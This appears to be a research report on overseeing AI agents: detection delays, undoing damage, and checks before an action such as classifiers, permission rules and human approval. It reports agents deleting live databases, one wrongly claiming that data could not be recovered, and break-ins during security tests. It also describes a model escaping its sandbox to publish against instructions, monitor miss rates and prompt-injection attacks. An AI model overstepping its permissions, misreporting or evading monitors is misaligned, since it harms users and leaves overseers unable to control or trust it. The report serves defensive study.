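*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) suggests how much a customer loses without the reasoning trace. In 10,506 cases where a hint had changed a model's answer, a keyword search found a reference to the hint in 87.9% of the traces but only 32.9% of the final answers. A summary of the trace may include some of the references missing from the answer, but the reviewer cannot check it against the original to see what the summarizer left out.

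A company that doesn't receive its agent's reasoning traces can instruct the agent to give a reason with each tool call. But that reason is part of the agent's output, which training has shaped to look helpful and harmless, so OpenAI's argument for trusting private reasoning doesn't apply to it. The stated reason is closer to the one a nurse picks from a list to open a patient's record than to a reasoning trace.

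## How much harm is done before a review can act, and can it be undone?

A reviewer can judge the log correctly and still be too late to prevent harm, because the agent keeps working until someone stops it. The lasting damage depends on how fast the agent works, how long the problem goes unnoticed, what the agent could reach and how much of its work the company can reverse.

### Counting the actions before a stop

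Suppose an agent takes *r* actions a minute, the detection delay is *d* minutes, and someone needs another *s* minutes to stop the agent. By then,

actions taken = r(d + s).

A review schedule that works for staff can be far too slow for an agent. If an agent takes 20 actions a minute, and the company needs 30 minutes to detect a problem and 5 to stop the agent, it will take 700 actions in that time. If detection takes a day, it will take 28,800, even if someone can then stop it instantly. A person who makes one change every three minutes makes about 12 in 35 minutes. To hold the agent to 12 actions, the company would have to detect the problem and stop the agent within 36 seconds.

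Twenty actions a minute is fast for a single agent. Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in a break-in that Anthropic documents action by action. The break-in lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the rate was roughly one to three actions a minute. But several agents working in parallel can easily exceed 20 a minute, and so can one program that an agent writes and runs.

To turn actions into losses, let *h* be the average harm per action, *L* the most harm the agent's permissions allow, and *u* the share of the harm that the company can undo. Then

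loss = (1 − u) × the smaller of h × r(d + s) and L.

Suppose the operations agent gets stuck in a loop and issues 20 refunds a minute, each of $50, to customers the company owes nothing, which costs $1,000 a minute. The account it pays from holds $200,000, stopping the agent takes five minutes, and the company eventually recovers 60% of the money. The table shows the company's final loss with and without a limit on the agent's refunds.

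| Detection delay | Agent can spend the full $200,000 | Agent can refund at most $5,000 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 30 minutes | $14,000 | $2,000 |
| One day | $80,000 | $2,000 |

If someone reads the log promptly, logging shortens the delay and so reduces the loss in the middle column. But without the refund limit, the account is empty after 200 minutes, so cutting the delay from a day to four hours would save nothing. The limit lowers *L*, after which the delay hardly matters. However, if the company really does owe customers $20,000, the agent will stop a quarter of the way through and wait for someone to raise the limit.

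The log also helps the company repair the harm, because it lists the customers who received the money. Without it, the company would have to compare every refund with every order. But the share of the harm that the company can undo tends to fall as the delay grows, because customers spend the money, old backups expire and other people's work comes to depend on the error. A slow review can therefore increase the loss both by allowing more errors to happen and by reducing how much can be undone.

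An average harm per action also hides how unevenly harm can be spread across actions. The damage from seven hundred mistaken refunds builds up gradually, but an agent with access to a live database can do all of its damage in one action.

### Databases deleted in seconds

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. Crane, the company's founder, wrote that a single request to the cloud provider Railway removed the database and the backups attached to it in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

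In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the deletion. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send the deletion request. The token gave access to everything in the user's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or environment, such as a test system. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Users had 48 hours to undo the same deletion if they made it on Railway's website, but a request sent directly by software took effect at once.

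Abdelwahab's article reproduces the agent's request almost in full, so the deletion was well recorded. The record could not have limited the damage, because the agent did all the harm in one action and nobody could have stepped in partway through. A token restricted to a test system would have prevented the agent from reaching the live database.

Tom's Hardware reports that Railway restored the database, apparently in full, after first indicating that it could not. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable to PocketOS, but Railway also keeps copies off site in case of disasters such as a data centre fire. PocketOS and its customers still lost the 30 hours.

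Similar confusion arose in July 2025, when an agent from the programming platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. LatestLY reproduces his posts from 18 July, in which he reported both the deletion and the successful rollback. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered databases.

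A customer who had believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed. An agent's claim about whether something can be undone is therefore no more reliable than its other explanations, and a company should practise restoring its data before it needs to. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, which limits what an agent can damage, and by improving its rollback system, which makes recovery more likely.

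Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, of which 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, the loss was at least partly permanent in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29%, and was easy to repair in 31%. The share of all such mistakes that cause permanent loss is probably below 40%, because people are more likely to complain publicly about a permanent loss than about one they fixed quickly.

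In the same collection, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases where their awareness was known. The two percentages come from somewhat different sets of reports, since many omitted one fact or the other, but late discovery seems too rare to explain most of the permanent losses, and noticing quickly often did not prevent them. The agents also often failed to report the harm. In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

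### Attacks that took hours

The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests developed much more slowly, so a prompt review could have stopped them. By action 69, Mythos 5 had settled on its plan to publish a malicious software package, but it did not publish one until about action 1,395. In between, it spent most of its time trying to register an email account and find a phone number. If its actions were evenly spaced, someone would have had between 7 and 24 hours to intervene. Anthropic said in July that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The reviewer would still have had to recognise the plan as dangerous, which Anthropic's monitor mostly failed to do when it could read the model's reasoning.

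Even in a long run, a reviewer may have little time to act. In the most aggressive of its four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the invented company it was supposed to attack. It found the real company at action 1,816, began downloading every user's email address at action 1,841 and deleted a user's account at action 1,911. Assuming again that the actions were evenly spaced, the download began 7 to 25 minutes after the discovery, and the deletion followed 30 to 90 minutes after the discovery. A reviewer with a 30-minute delay would have been too late to protect the email addresses but might have saved the account.

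How long it takes to stop an agent also depends on the method. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the message. Telling an agent to stop is therefore less dependable than cancelling its passwords or shutting down the program that runs it. Even a shutdown may leave something behind, such as the remote-control script that Anthropic's internal research model installed on another company's system.

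### Which actions are reversible?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are. The table lists the classes, with an example of each for the operations agent.

| Class | What recovery involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Searching the support tickets |
| R1: restorable | The earlier state can be put back exactly | Editing billing code that has a version history and is not yet in use |
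| R2: compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Renting a server for a test, then shutting it down and paying for the hour |
| R3: hard to recover | A person or outside organisation has to help, or the effort has no clear limit | Refunding 400 customers the company owes nothing, then asking for the money back |
| R4: irreversible | Nothing can recall the consequence or make up for it | Emailing one customer's purchase history to another |

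An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it completely, whoever restores it already has permission to write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log may meet the first requirement without meeting either of the others. The second requirement slightly favours broad access, because an agent that can delete payments but not create them cannot restore the ones it deletes.

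Whether an action is classed as restorable also depends on preparation. Deleting 400 payments is restorable if the company copied the rows first and nobody has used the altered records, but it may be irreversible if no copy exists. Waghmare and Sufi's software does not make copies, but it can class an action as restorable on condition that a copy is made. If nobody confirms the copy before the action runs, the software returns the action to the stricter class.

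Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They judged that 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, they classed 115 (57%) as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. These are counts of tools, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

The labels are also drafts. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. Many of the disagreements were about who might see a change and who would have to repair it. Because Sufi was the only reviewer and also an author, the ratings don't establish which labels are right, but they do suggest that a company can easily overestimate how much it could undo.

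### Ways to repair the damage

In *GoEX*, an early proposal for reviewing agents' actions after they happen, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that would perform it. This is often true. The manager who reported the double charges can see from a customer's balance whether a refund was right, but might not understand the database query behind it. The researchers recognised that checking afterwards is risky if results are permanent, so their system offered an undo function where possible and otherwise limited the potential damage.

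For databases, they described two kinds of undo. In the first, a language model writes a reverse operation for each change, and the system tests both on a small artificial copy of the database. The test may miss something, so the reversal isn't guaranteed to work. In the second, the system uses the database's own transactions to keep the change provisional until the user accepts or cancels it. This is more dependable, but other users may have to wait for that decision before they can make changes. On a live payment database, a half-hour review could hold up customers for that long.

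Patil and colleagues made an early argument for checking agents' work afterwards, but they had no way to undo a sent email. They suggested restricting the agent's permissions there instead, so that it could read emails but not send them.

A **snapshot** is a copy of a system's state at one moment. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a programming agent whose log stores the contents of each file before the agent changes it, so a user can reverse the change with one command. The log makes this possible only because it holds the old contents. If the operations agent's log contained just the command that deleted the payments, the company would know what had happened but couldn't restore the payments from the log. OpenDev's log covers only changes made through the agent's own file tools, so the system also takes snapshots of the project to cover other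 changes.

If the company restores the deleted payments but the agent's working text still records the duplicates as removed, the agent will continue from a mistaken premise. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. But an agent returned to an earlier point may forget that it has already issued a refund and issue it again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence that guards against such repeats by recording the effects that a restoration cannot reverse.

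**Delayed deletion.** After the PocketOS incident, Railway began to delay every deletion by 48 hours, including those that software requests directly. It also began to delay the removal of backups. This extends the time for review from nine seconds to two days, so a company that reads its logs daily could catch a mistaken deletion and cancel it. A company that reads them only on weekdays could still miss one. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026, a Friday. If the agent had deleted something that nobody used over the weekend, a 48-hour delay would have run out on Sunday, before the company checked its logs.

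**Compensating transactions.** Some actions can't be undone by restoring an earlier state, but a second action can offset them, as cancelling a hotel booking offsets making it. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of this idea for agents to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. In that pattern, a long job consists of small steps, each paired with a compensating step. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *POLAR* works out a recovery sequence before the action runs, so that a person can inspect the sequence first.

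*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a program that uses the log to undo an agent's actions. The program works out which completed actions depended on others and undoes the dependent ones first. For example, if an agent opened a customer account and then placed an order from it, the program cancels the order before it closes the account. The process starts when a tool call fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works. A mistaken refund would not start it, because the payment provider accepts that refund like any other. A person or a monitor would have to notice the mistake and start the process.

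**Staging.** A system can also hold an agent's changes in a separate area until someone accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does this:

1. The agent edits or deletes a file. YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original file alone.
2. The agent sees the files as if the change had taken effect, so it can continue its work.
3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot.
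4. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and accepts or discards them. The agent cannot accept its own changes.

Staging keeps much of the appeal of broad access, because the agent can work through a whole task without asking permission for each edit. But it is a preventive control, since the user reviews the finished work before it affects anything else. A slow review therefore delays the benefit rather than increasing the harm. Staging suits files and code better than an operations agent's other work, because a company cannot issue a refund provisionally while it decides whether to approve it.

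### How well recovery works

Few agent systems offer any way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27. Those 27 include systems that only correct an agent's stored facts, and the survey found that reversing effects on the outside world, such as payments and deletions, was rarer still.

Agents rarely repair their own mistakes unless told to. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Without explicit recovery instructions, the agents returned to an earlier state less than 1% of the time on average, and their written reasoning suggests that they rarely tried.

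Agents did much better when software called YoloFS showed them what they had done and let them undo it easily. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors deleted two source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes as normal in the other three, including one where a script for releasing software deleted the source code folder. Without YoloFS, it avoided the damage in only one task, by examining the program first and asking the user.

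YoloFS still held the changes from those three tasks for the user to reject, so the original files were safe in all 11. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether users would reject them. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted file is easier to notice in a list of three changes than in a list of 300.

Restoring an earlier copy of a file can destroy work done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, had someone else edit a different paragraph afterwards, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four versions of the file. Restoring the whole file removed the agent's edit every time, but also erased the later work. The second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left the file alone and referred the problem to a person. The third method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit,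 which worked in all four cases. When both edits were on the same line, this method also left the decision to a person.

A database can have the same problem on a larger scale. If the company notices the deleted payments after a day and restores yesterday's snapshot, it gets the payments back but loses every order customers have placed since. It would do better to restore only the missing rows, using the list in the log, and check whether anyone has changed the related records in the meantime. This gets harder the longer the deletion goes unnoticed, because more people will have worked with the data.

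Someone also has to choose among possible repairs. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans and found that people preferred quick repairs aimed at the immediate problem to more thorough ones. When two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance. Li and colleagues then trained a model on these preferences and had it choose among an agent's plans in 50 test scenarios, such as removing a malicious program or recovering a file. Human judges rated the results 120 Elo points above those of the unaided agent, which means they would prefer the chosen plan about two times in three.

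That is a useful improvement, but it is measured by which repair people preferred, not by how much damage the repair reversed. In every scenario, the agent also started with the information that something had gone wrong, whereas a company that relies on its logs has to discover that first.

### What no rollback can reach

The company can undo an agent's actions on systems it controls, but it cannot delete a copy from a stranger's computer or make someone forget a message. The effects of an action can also spread well beyond what the agent itself did.

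In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI described a case from its internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet, then submitted its code publicly.

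OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 submitted while another company was evaluating Claude. This did little harm, and the contestants gained a better method. But OpenAI could no longer choose whether to publish, even after closing the submission. If the model had uploaded a customer database instead, readers would have had the data just as quickly. A reviewer's last chance to prevent the disclosure was during the hour the model spent looking for a way out.

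The malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded spread in a similar way, reaching a new system every four minutes on average in the hour before its removal. The formula r(d + s) doesn't count these installations, because other people's computers carried them out. Stopping the agent right after the upload would have kept it from using the login details that one victim's system leaked, but the package would have kept spreading until the repository removed it. Removal prevented new installations but didn't help the 15 systems that already had the package. The victim had to replace the leaked login details to make them useless, which required someone to tell it about the leak.

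Leaked login details can be replaced, like the battle plans in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, but a customer's medical history or home address cannot. If the operations agent emails a list of customers and their purchases to the wrong person, the company can ask the recipient to delete it but cannot check that they have. The log helps the company work out whose details were on the list so that it can warn them. Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to let an agent change files provisionally, but it can block the agent from opening a sensitive file until the user agrees, because no later command can undo the reading of a secret.

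## How do checks before an action work, and what do they cost?

A gate checks an action before it runs, so the company has nothing to undo when the gate stops a harmful one. The check can use much of what a good log contains, such as the user's request, the earlier tool calls and the exact arguments of the next one. But it happens before the action's result is known, and wrongly stopping a harmless action delays legitimate work. The table shows how five kinds of gate might treat the double-charge job.

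| Gate | Input | Decision | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions for one task | The type of task and the access the agent wants | Does fixing double charges include changing the billing code? | Temporary access or a refusal | The job needs something nobody listed |
| Fixed rules | The tool's name and arguments | Is the refund $100 or less? | The call runs or fails | A refund of $49 to the wrong customer passes |
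| Classifying model | The manager's request and the agent's tool calls | Does "fix the problem" cover deleting these payments? | The call runs, or the agent receives the reason for the block | The model treats a vague request as permission |
| Human approval | A prompt describing the action | Should the agent refund 400 customers? | The call runs, or the agent has to stop or change course | The person approves without reading |
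| Trajectory monitor | Everything the agent has done so far | Are these steps together leading to a forbidden outcome? | The run continues or pauses for a person | The monitor recognises the pattern after the damaging step |

### Permissions that end with the task

In Silverlock's design, the company writes a template for each type of task in advance. A template for billing complaints might let the agent read tickets and payments and issue refunds of up to $100. When the support manager starts the job, the software grants the agent only the permissions that both the template and the manager's own authority allow. The harness receives a credential that works only for this job and expires by the time the job ends. Any request outside those permissions fails, whatever the agent has read or concluded.

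The grant can shrink during the job but cannot grow. Silverlock describes a finance agent that collects a report from a payment processor each night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to a chat channel. Before the system releases protected data to the agent, it closes the agent's connections to the processor and to vendor support, but the agent can still post its summary. If a planted instruction then caused the agent to try to send the data to either one, the attempt would fail because the connection would already be closed.

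The operations agent is harder to restrict in this way because it has to email customers after reading their records. The company could allow it to send only a standard message to the address on each customer's account, but someone would have to set that up. A bigger problem is that the template's author may not foresee everything a job needs. If the template leaves out the billing code, the agent can find the fault but cannot repair it, and someone has to authorise a new job with wider access. A template is well worth writing for a nightly reconciliation, but much less so for a one-off job.

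### Fixed rules over tools and arguments

A company could simply instruct its agent never to refund more than $100. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an instruction in a project file as a preference and a permission rule as a control. The harness enforces a rule whether or not the model remembers it. A rule for the refund tool might be:

allow issue_refund if amount ≤ $100 and the payment belongs to a customer named in the tickets.

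Ordinary code can check this without using a model. Shah and Kathrotia point out that such checks add only logging and comparison, whereas a model that reads untrusted text may follow instructions planted in it. They also describe a compromise in which a model extracts facts from the text and a fixed rule determines the decision.

Writing suitable rules for every task is difficult. Progent, a system from 2025, has a language model draft a list of permitted tools and arguments from the user's request, then update the list as results arrive. Once the operations agent has found a duplicate payment, for example, the updated list could restrict the refund tool to that payment.

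Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured how much unnecessary access Progent and four other defences leave open. They used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent handles someone's email, bank account, travel or chat messages while attackers plant instructions in what it reads. At each stage of a task, they checked whether each defence would allow tool calls that the task didn't need. They weighted an irreversible call involving money or other people 27 times as heavily as a harmless lookup.

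When Sharma and colleagues counted each unnecessary call once, Progent allowed about 10% of the weighted total of those calls. A list of permitted tools with no limits on their arguments allowed 36%, and a list of exact arguments taken from the answer key allowed 0.2%. In one task, the agent has to raise a rent payment to 1,200, but Progent would also have let it set the payment to 0.01. With Claude Sonnet 5 drafting Progent's rules, the agent completed 87.6% of tasks, the same share as without Progent.

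### The intent-graph study

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a plan that stays fixed for the whole task. Before the agent reads anything, a language model writes the plan, called an intent graph, from the user's request and the list of available tools. The graph lists the tools the task needs, any arguments the request already determines, and which steps must come before others. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the graph.

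In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes a planted instruction to email an attacker, but the code blocks the email because the plan has no step that sends one. The instruction cannot add a step because the model finished the plan before the agent read the description.

Each check took a median of 5.7 microseconds, so the checks in a run with 40 tool calls would take about a quarter of a millisecond in total. Writing the plan took much longer, with a median of 3.6 seconds per task.

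Shavit replayed logged runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 76 tasks not used in development. Without a defence, 45.7% of the attacks had succeeded. The full check would have reduced this to 3.3%, but it also flagged at least one call in 40% of the harmless tasks. A flag either blocks the call or sends it for review. The table shows what each part of the plan contributed.

| What the code checks | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with a flagged call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
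|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None | None |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The list of tools stops more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Adding the order of steps prevents a further 2.2% of attacks from succeeding but nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call. Some blocks are hard to avoid because the plan left out a necessary tool in about 15% of the harmless tasks. Noyan's model had the same difficulty when it predicted permissions from a task's description.

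Because many of the flagged calls only looked something up, Shavit tried letting the agent read the user's own data without a check. With rules for tools and arguments, this reduced the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 8.8%. The share of attacks that did harm stayed at 4.3%. (The table's figure of 5.5% is higher because it also counts attacks that began with an unflagged lookup, even if the code would have caught the harmful step after it.) Fetching web pages still needed a check, because an agent can leak data by putting it into the address it requests. Likewise, the operations agent could read payment data without a check only if the company checks every way of sending that data elsewhere.

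Shavit also had a reasoning model review the calls that remained flagged, without showing it any tool results. The model took a median of 3.6 seconds per call. In the version with free reading and no rules on order, it cleared 25% of the harmless calls and none of the 226 harmful ones.

Replaying old runs cannot show what an agent would do after a check blocked its action. Models sometimes look for a way around a block, so the study may overstate how much the check protects. An agent may also find a legitimate way to finish, so counting every blocked task as a failure overstates how many tasks are lost. AgentDojo's own tool filter, which chooses the relevant tools before the agent starts, reduced attack success to 6.5% in live runs without reducing the number of tasks completed.

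GPT-4o was also unusually easy to mislead compared with current models. In a live trial with the newer GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so Shavit did not test the defended versions. A company with a recent model should therefore expect a smaller benefit than the fall from 45.7% to 3.3%. It may still face many of the false alarms, which depend mainly on how well the plan covers what the task requires.

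### A model that judges each action

A fixed rule cannot settle whether "fix the problem" covers deleting 3,000 payments. Claude Code's auto mode gives this kind of decision to a separate model, the classifier. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. The software lets some calls through without consulting the classifier. These include reading files and editing files inside the project, where version control makes changes easy to review. The user's own rules also apply, except for rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.
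2. For every other call, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.
3. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the call, a second stage reasons about the same input before deciding.
4. If the classifier allows the call, it runs. If not, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask.

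Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier prevents them from swaying it the way Mythos 5's reasoning swayed Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor. Withholding tool results keeps the classifier from reading instructions planted in them. But the classifier then lacks evidence that might justify an action. For example, it would see the operations agent's command to delete certain payments, but not the search that identified them as duplicates.

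Of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. If each call in a 40-call run had an independent 0.4% chance of a wrongful block, about 15% of runs would include at least one. Most of those runs would probably lose only a little time, because the agent can try again. Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 92.4% to 89.0%. The classifier also uses extra tokens, though Anthropic stopped charging its subscribers for them in August 2026.

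Auto mode stops real mistakes. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

Anthropic also replayed three of the 2026 break-ins through auto mode. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the 7% may be so low because that run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and auto mode's instructions exempt the intended activities of such exercises from blocking to avoid false alarms.

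Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have stopped two of the three attacks. Its limits on denials, three in a row or 20 per session, help explain how it could do so while allowing a third or more of the actions. If denials fell at random, three in a row would come after about seven actions at a denial rate of 66%, 11 at 55% and 3,100 at 7%. Even at 7%, the session would reach 20 denials after about 290 actions. The user would then have to recognise the attack.

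### When the user has not stated the limits

An independent test produced much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the classifiers in three coding agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The classifiers approved most actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised: 54% in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three distinguished permitted actions from forbidden ones.

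But the classifiers often had no information about the limits. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files connected with a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, a limit the request does not mention. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying whose files or jobs the agent could change, and in which part of the system. With this sentence, the classifiers approved between 8% and 26% of the same forbidden actions and blocked only 2% to 3% of the permitted ones. Switching to a stronger model had not consistently improved the results. The extra sentence also changed the agents' behaviour: when the agents repeated all the tasks with it, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

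These are best-case results because the researchers wrote the sentences using the answer key. Still, the support manager could easily add "refund only the customers who complained, and don't delete any payments without asking me". That instruction applies least privilege in ordinary language, without a list of tools.

The next table brings together five tests of auto mode. They used different versions of it, so the differences are only a rough guide.

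| What auto mode had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Attacks inserted by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 human testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude went too far | 17% |
| 24 actions outside limits that the user had not stated | 54% |

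The classifier does best when an action looks dangerous in itself, and worst when the danger depends on what the user meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from the real cases, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

### Trying the action on a copy

The command that starts the operations agent's clean-up program looks the same whether the program deletes two payments or all of them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, then runs the command in the workspace with the network disabled. A model then receives a short report of what changed, which protected files the command read and what it tried to contact. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

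Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. The damage occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six other systems, including auto mode and YoloFS. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of these. Systems that judged only the text tended to block both versions.

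Caper works only for effects that the company can contain. The operations agent could try its deletion on a copy of the payment database, and the report would show how many rows were deleted. A trial without network access could show an attempt to contact the payment provider, but not whether the right customer would get the money.

### Asking a person

A person may know things that appear in neither the request nor the log, such as that the finance team is closing its accounts today, but they can only use that knowledge if they read the approval prompt. Anthropic's earlier figure, before the 97% approval rate, was 93%. High approval rates alone do not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The study in which testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, and did worse as sessions went on, is much better evidence of fatigue.

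Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so adding a tired person behind the classifier would have made little difference.

This comparison favors the classifier because the commands were obviously dangerous. Yang and colleagues' tasks, with their unstated limits, would have tested more fairly what people can add. An employee may know that a file belongs to a colleague even if the request never mentioned it.

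Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. According to a model that graded the harm, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it doesn't show that the mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

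Fatigue depends on the number of prompts, which the company can control. If the operations agent makes 2,000 runs a week with 40 tool calls each, spending ten seconds to approve every call takes about 220 hours, or the working week of five or six people. If the company instead requires approval only for refunds above $100 and deletions from the live database, and these come up 50 times a week, one person can spend two minutes on each and finish in under two hours. Silverlock also wants to reserve approvals for decisions that warrant them, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

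Whether an approver catches a mistake also depends on what the approval prompt shows. Few support managers could find the fault in a database query, but many would hesitate if the prompt showed "delete 3,112 payments, of which 400 have no matching duplicate". A trial run on a copy of the database could provide those numbers.

### What a gate that can only halt can enforce

One common type of gate watches a program's steps and can only halt it. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such a gate, however accurate, can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens".

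Suppose a program must not send a message after reading a file. The gate only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows every action until the first read, and after that it blocks only sending. This works because any violation happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can undo it.

A gate that can only halt an agent cannot enforce a rule that requires an action, such as a rule that every customer who pays must receive the service. After the payment but before the delivery, the seller has not broken the rule, because the delivery may still come. If the gate halts the seller then, the customer never gets the service, but if it lets the seller continue, the seller may never deliver. Similarly, a gate can stop the operations agent from refunding one payment twice, but it cannot make the agent refund everyone the company overcharged. A reviewer who reads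 the log later can at least notice a missing refund.

Auto mode tells the program about the block and lets it try something else, but this does not extend the range of rules a monitor can enforce. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress a program's actions or insert its own. Such a monitor might hold back a payment until the delivery is ready, or issue the missing refund itself.

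Schneider's analysis also explains why some false blocks are unavoidable. Whether an email reveals a customer's record depends partly on whether the email would have changed if the record had been different. One run cannot show this, so a halting gate has to enforce a stricter rule, such as no emails after reading any record, which also blocks harmless emails. Even the stricter rule works only if the gate, like a complete log, covers every way of sending a message, and Schneider warned that some of these may lie deep inside the system.

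### Steps that are acceptable one by one

The rule about reading and sending also shows why a gate that judges each action separately can fail. The operations agent's job includes reading customers' addresses and posting files to a folder it shares with a supplier. If a posted file contains the addresses, the two steps together leak them. Each of the five $96 refunds in the earlier example passes the $100 limit, but together they get round it. A fixed rule can cover either case by tracking the running total or what the agent has read, but only if someone thought of the combination beforehand. A trajectory monitor checks for forbidden outcomes more generally.

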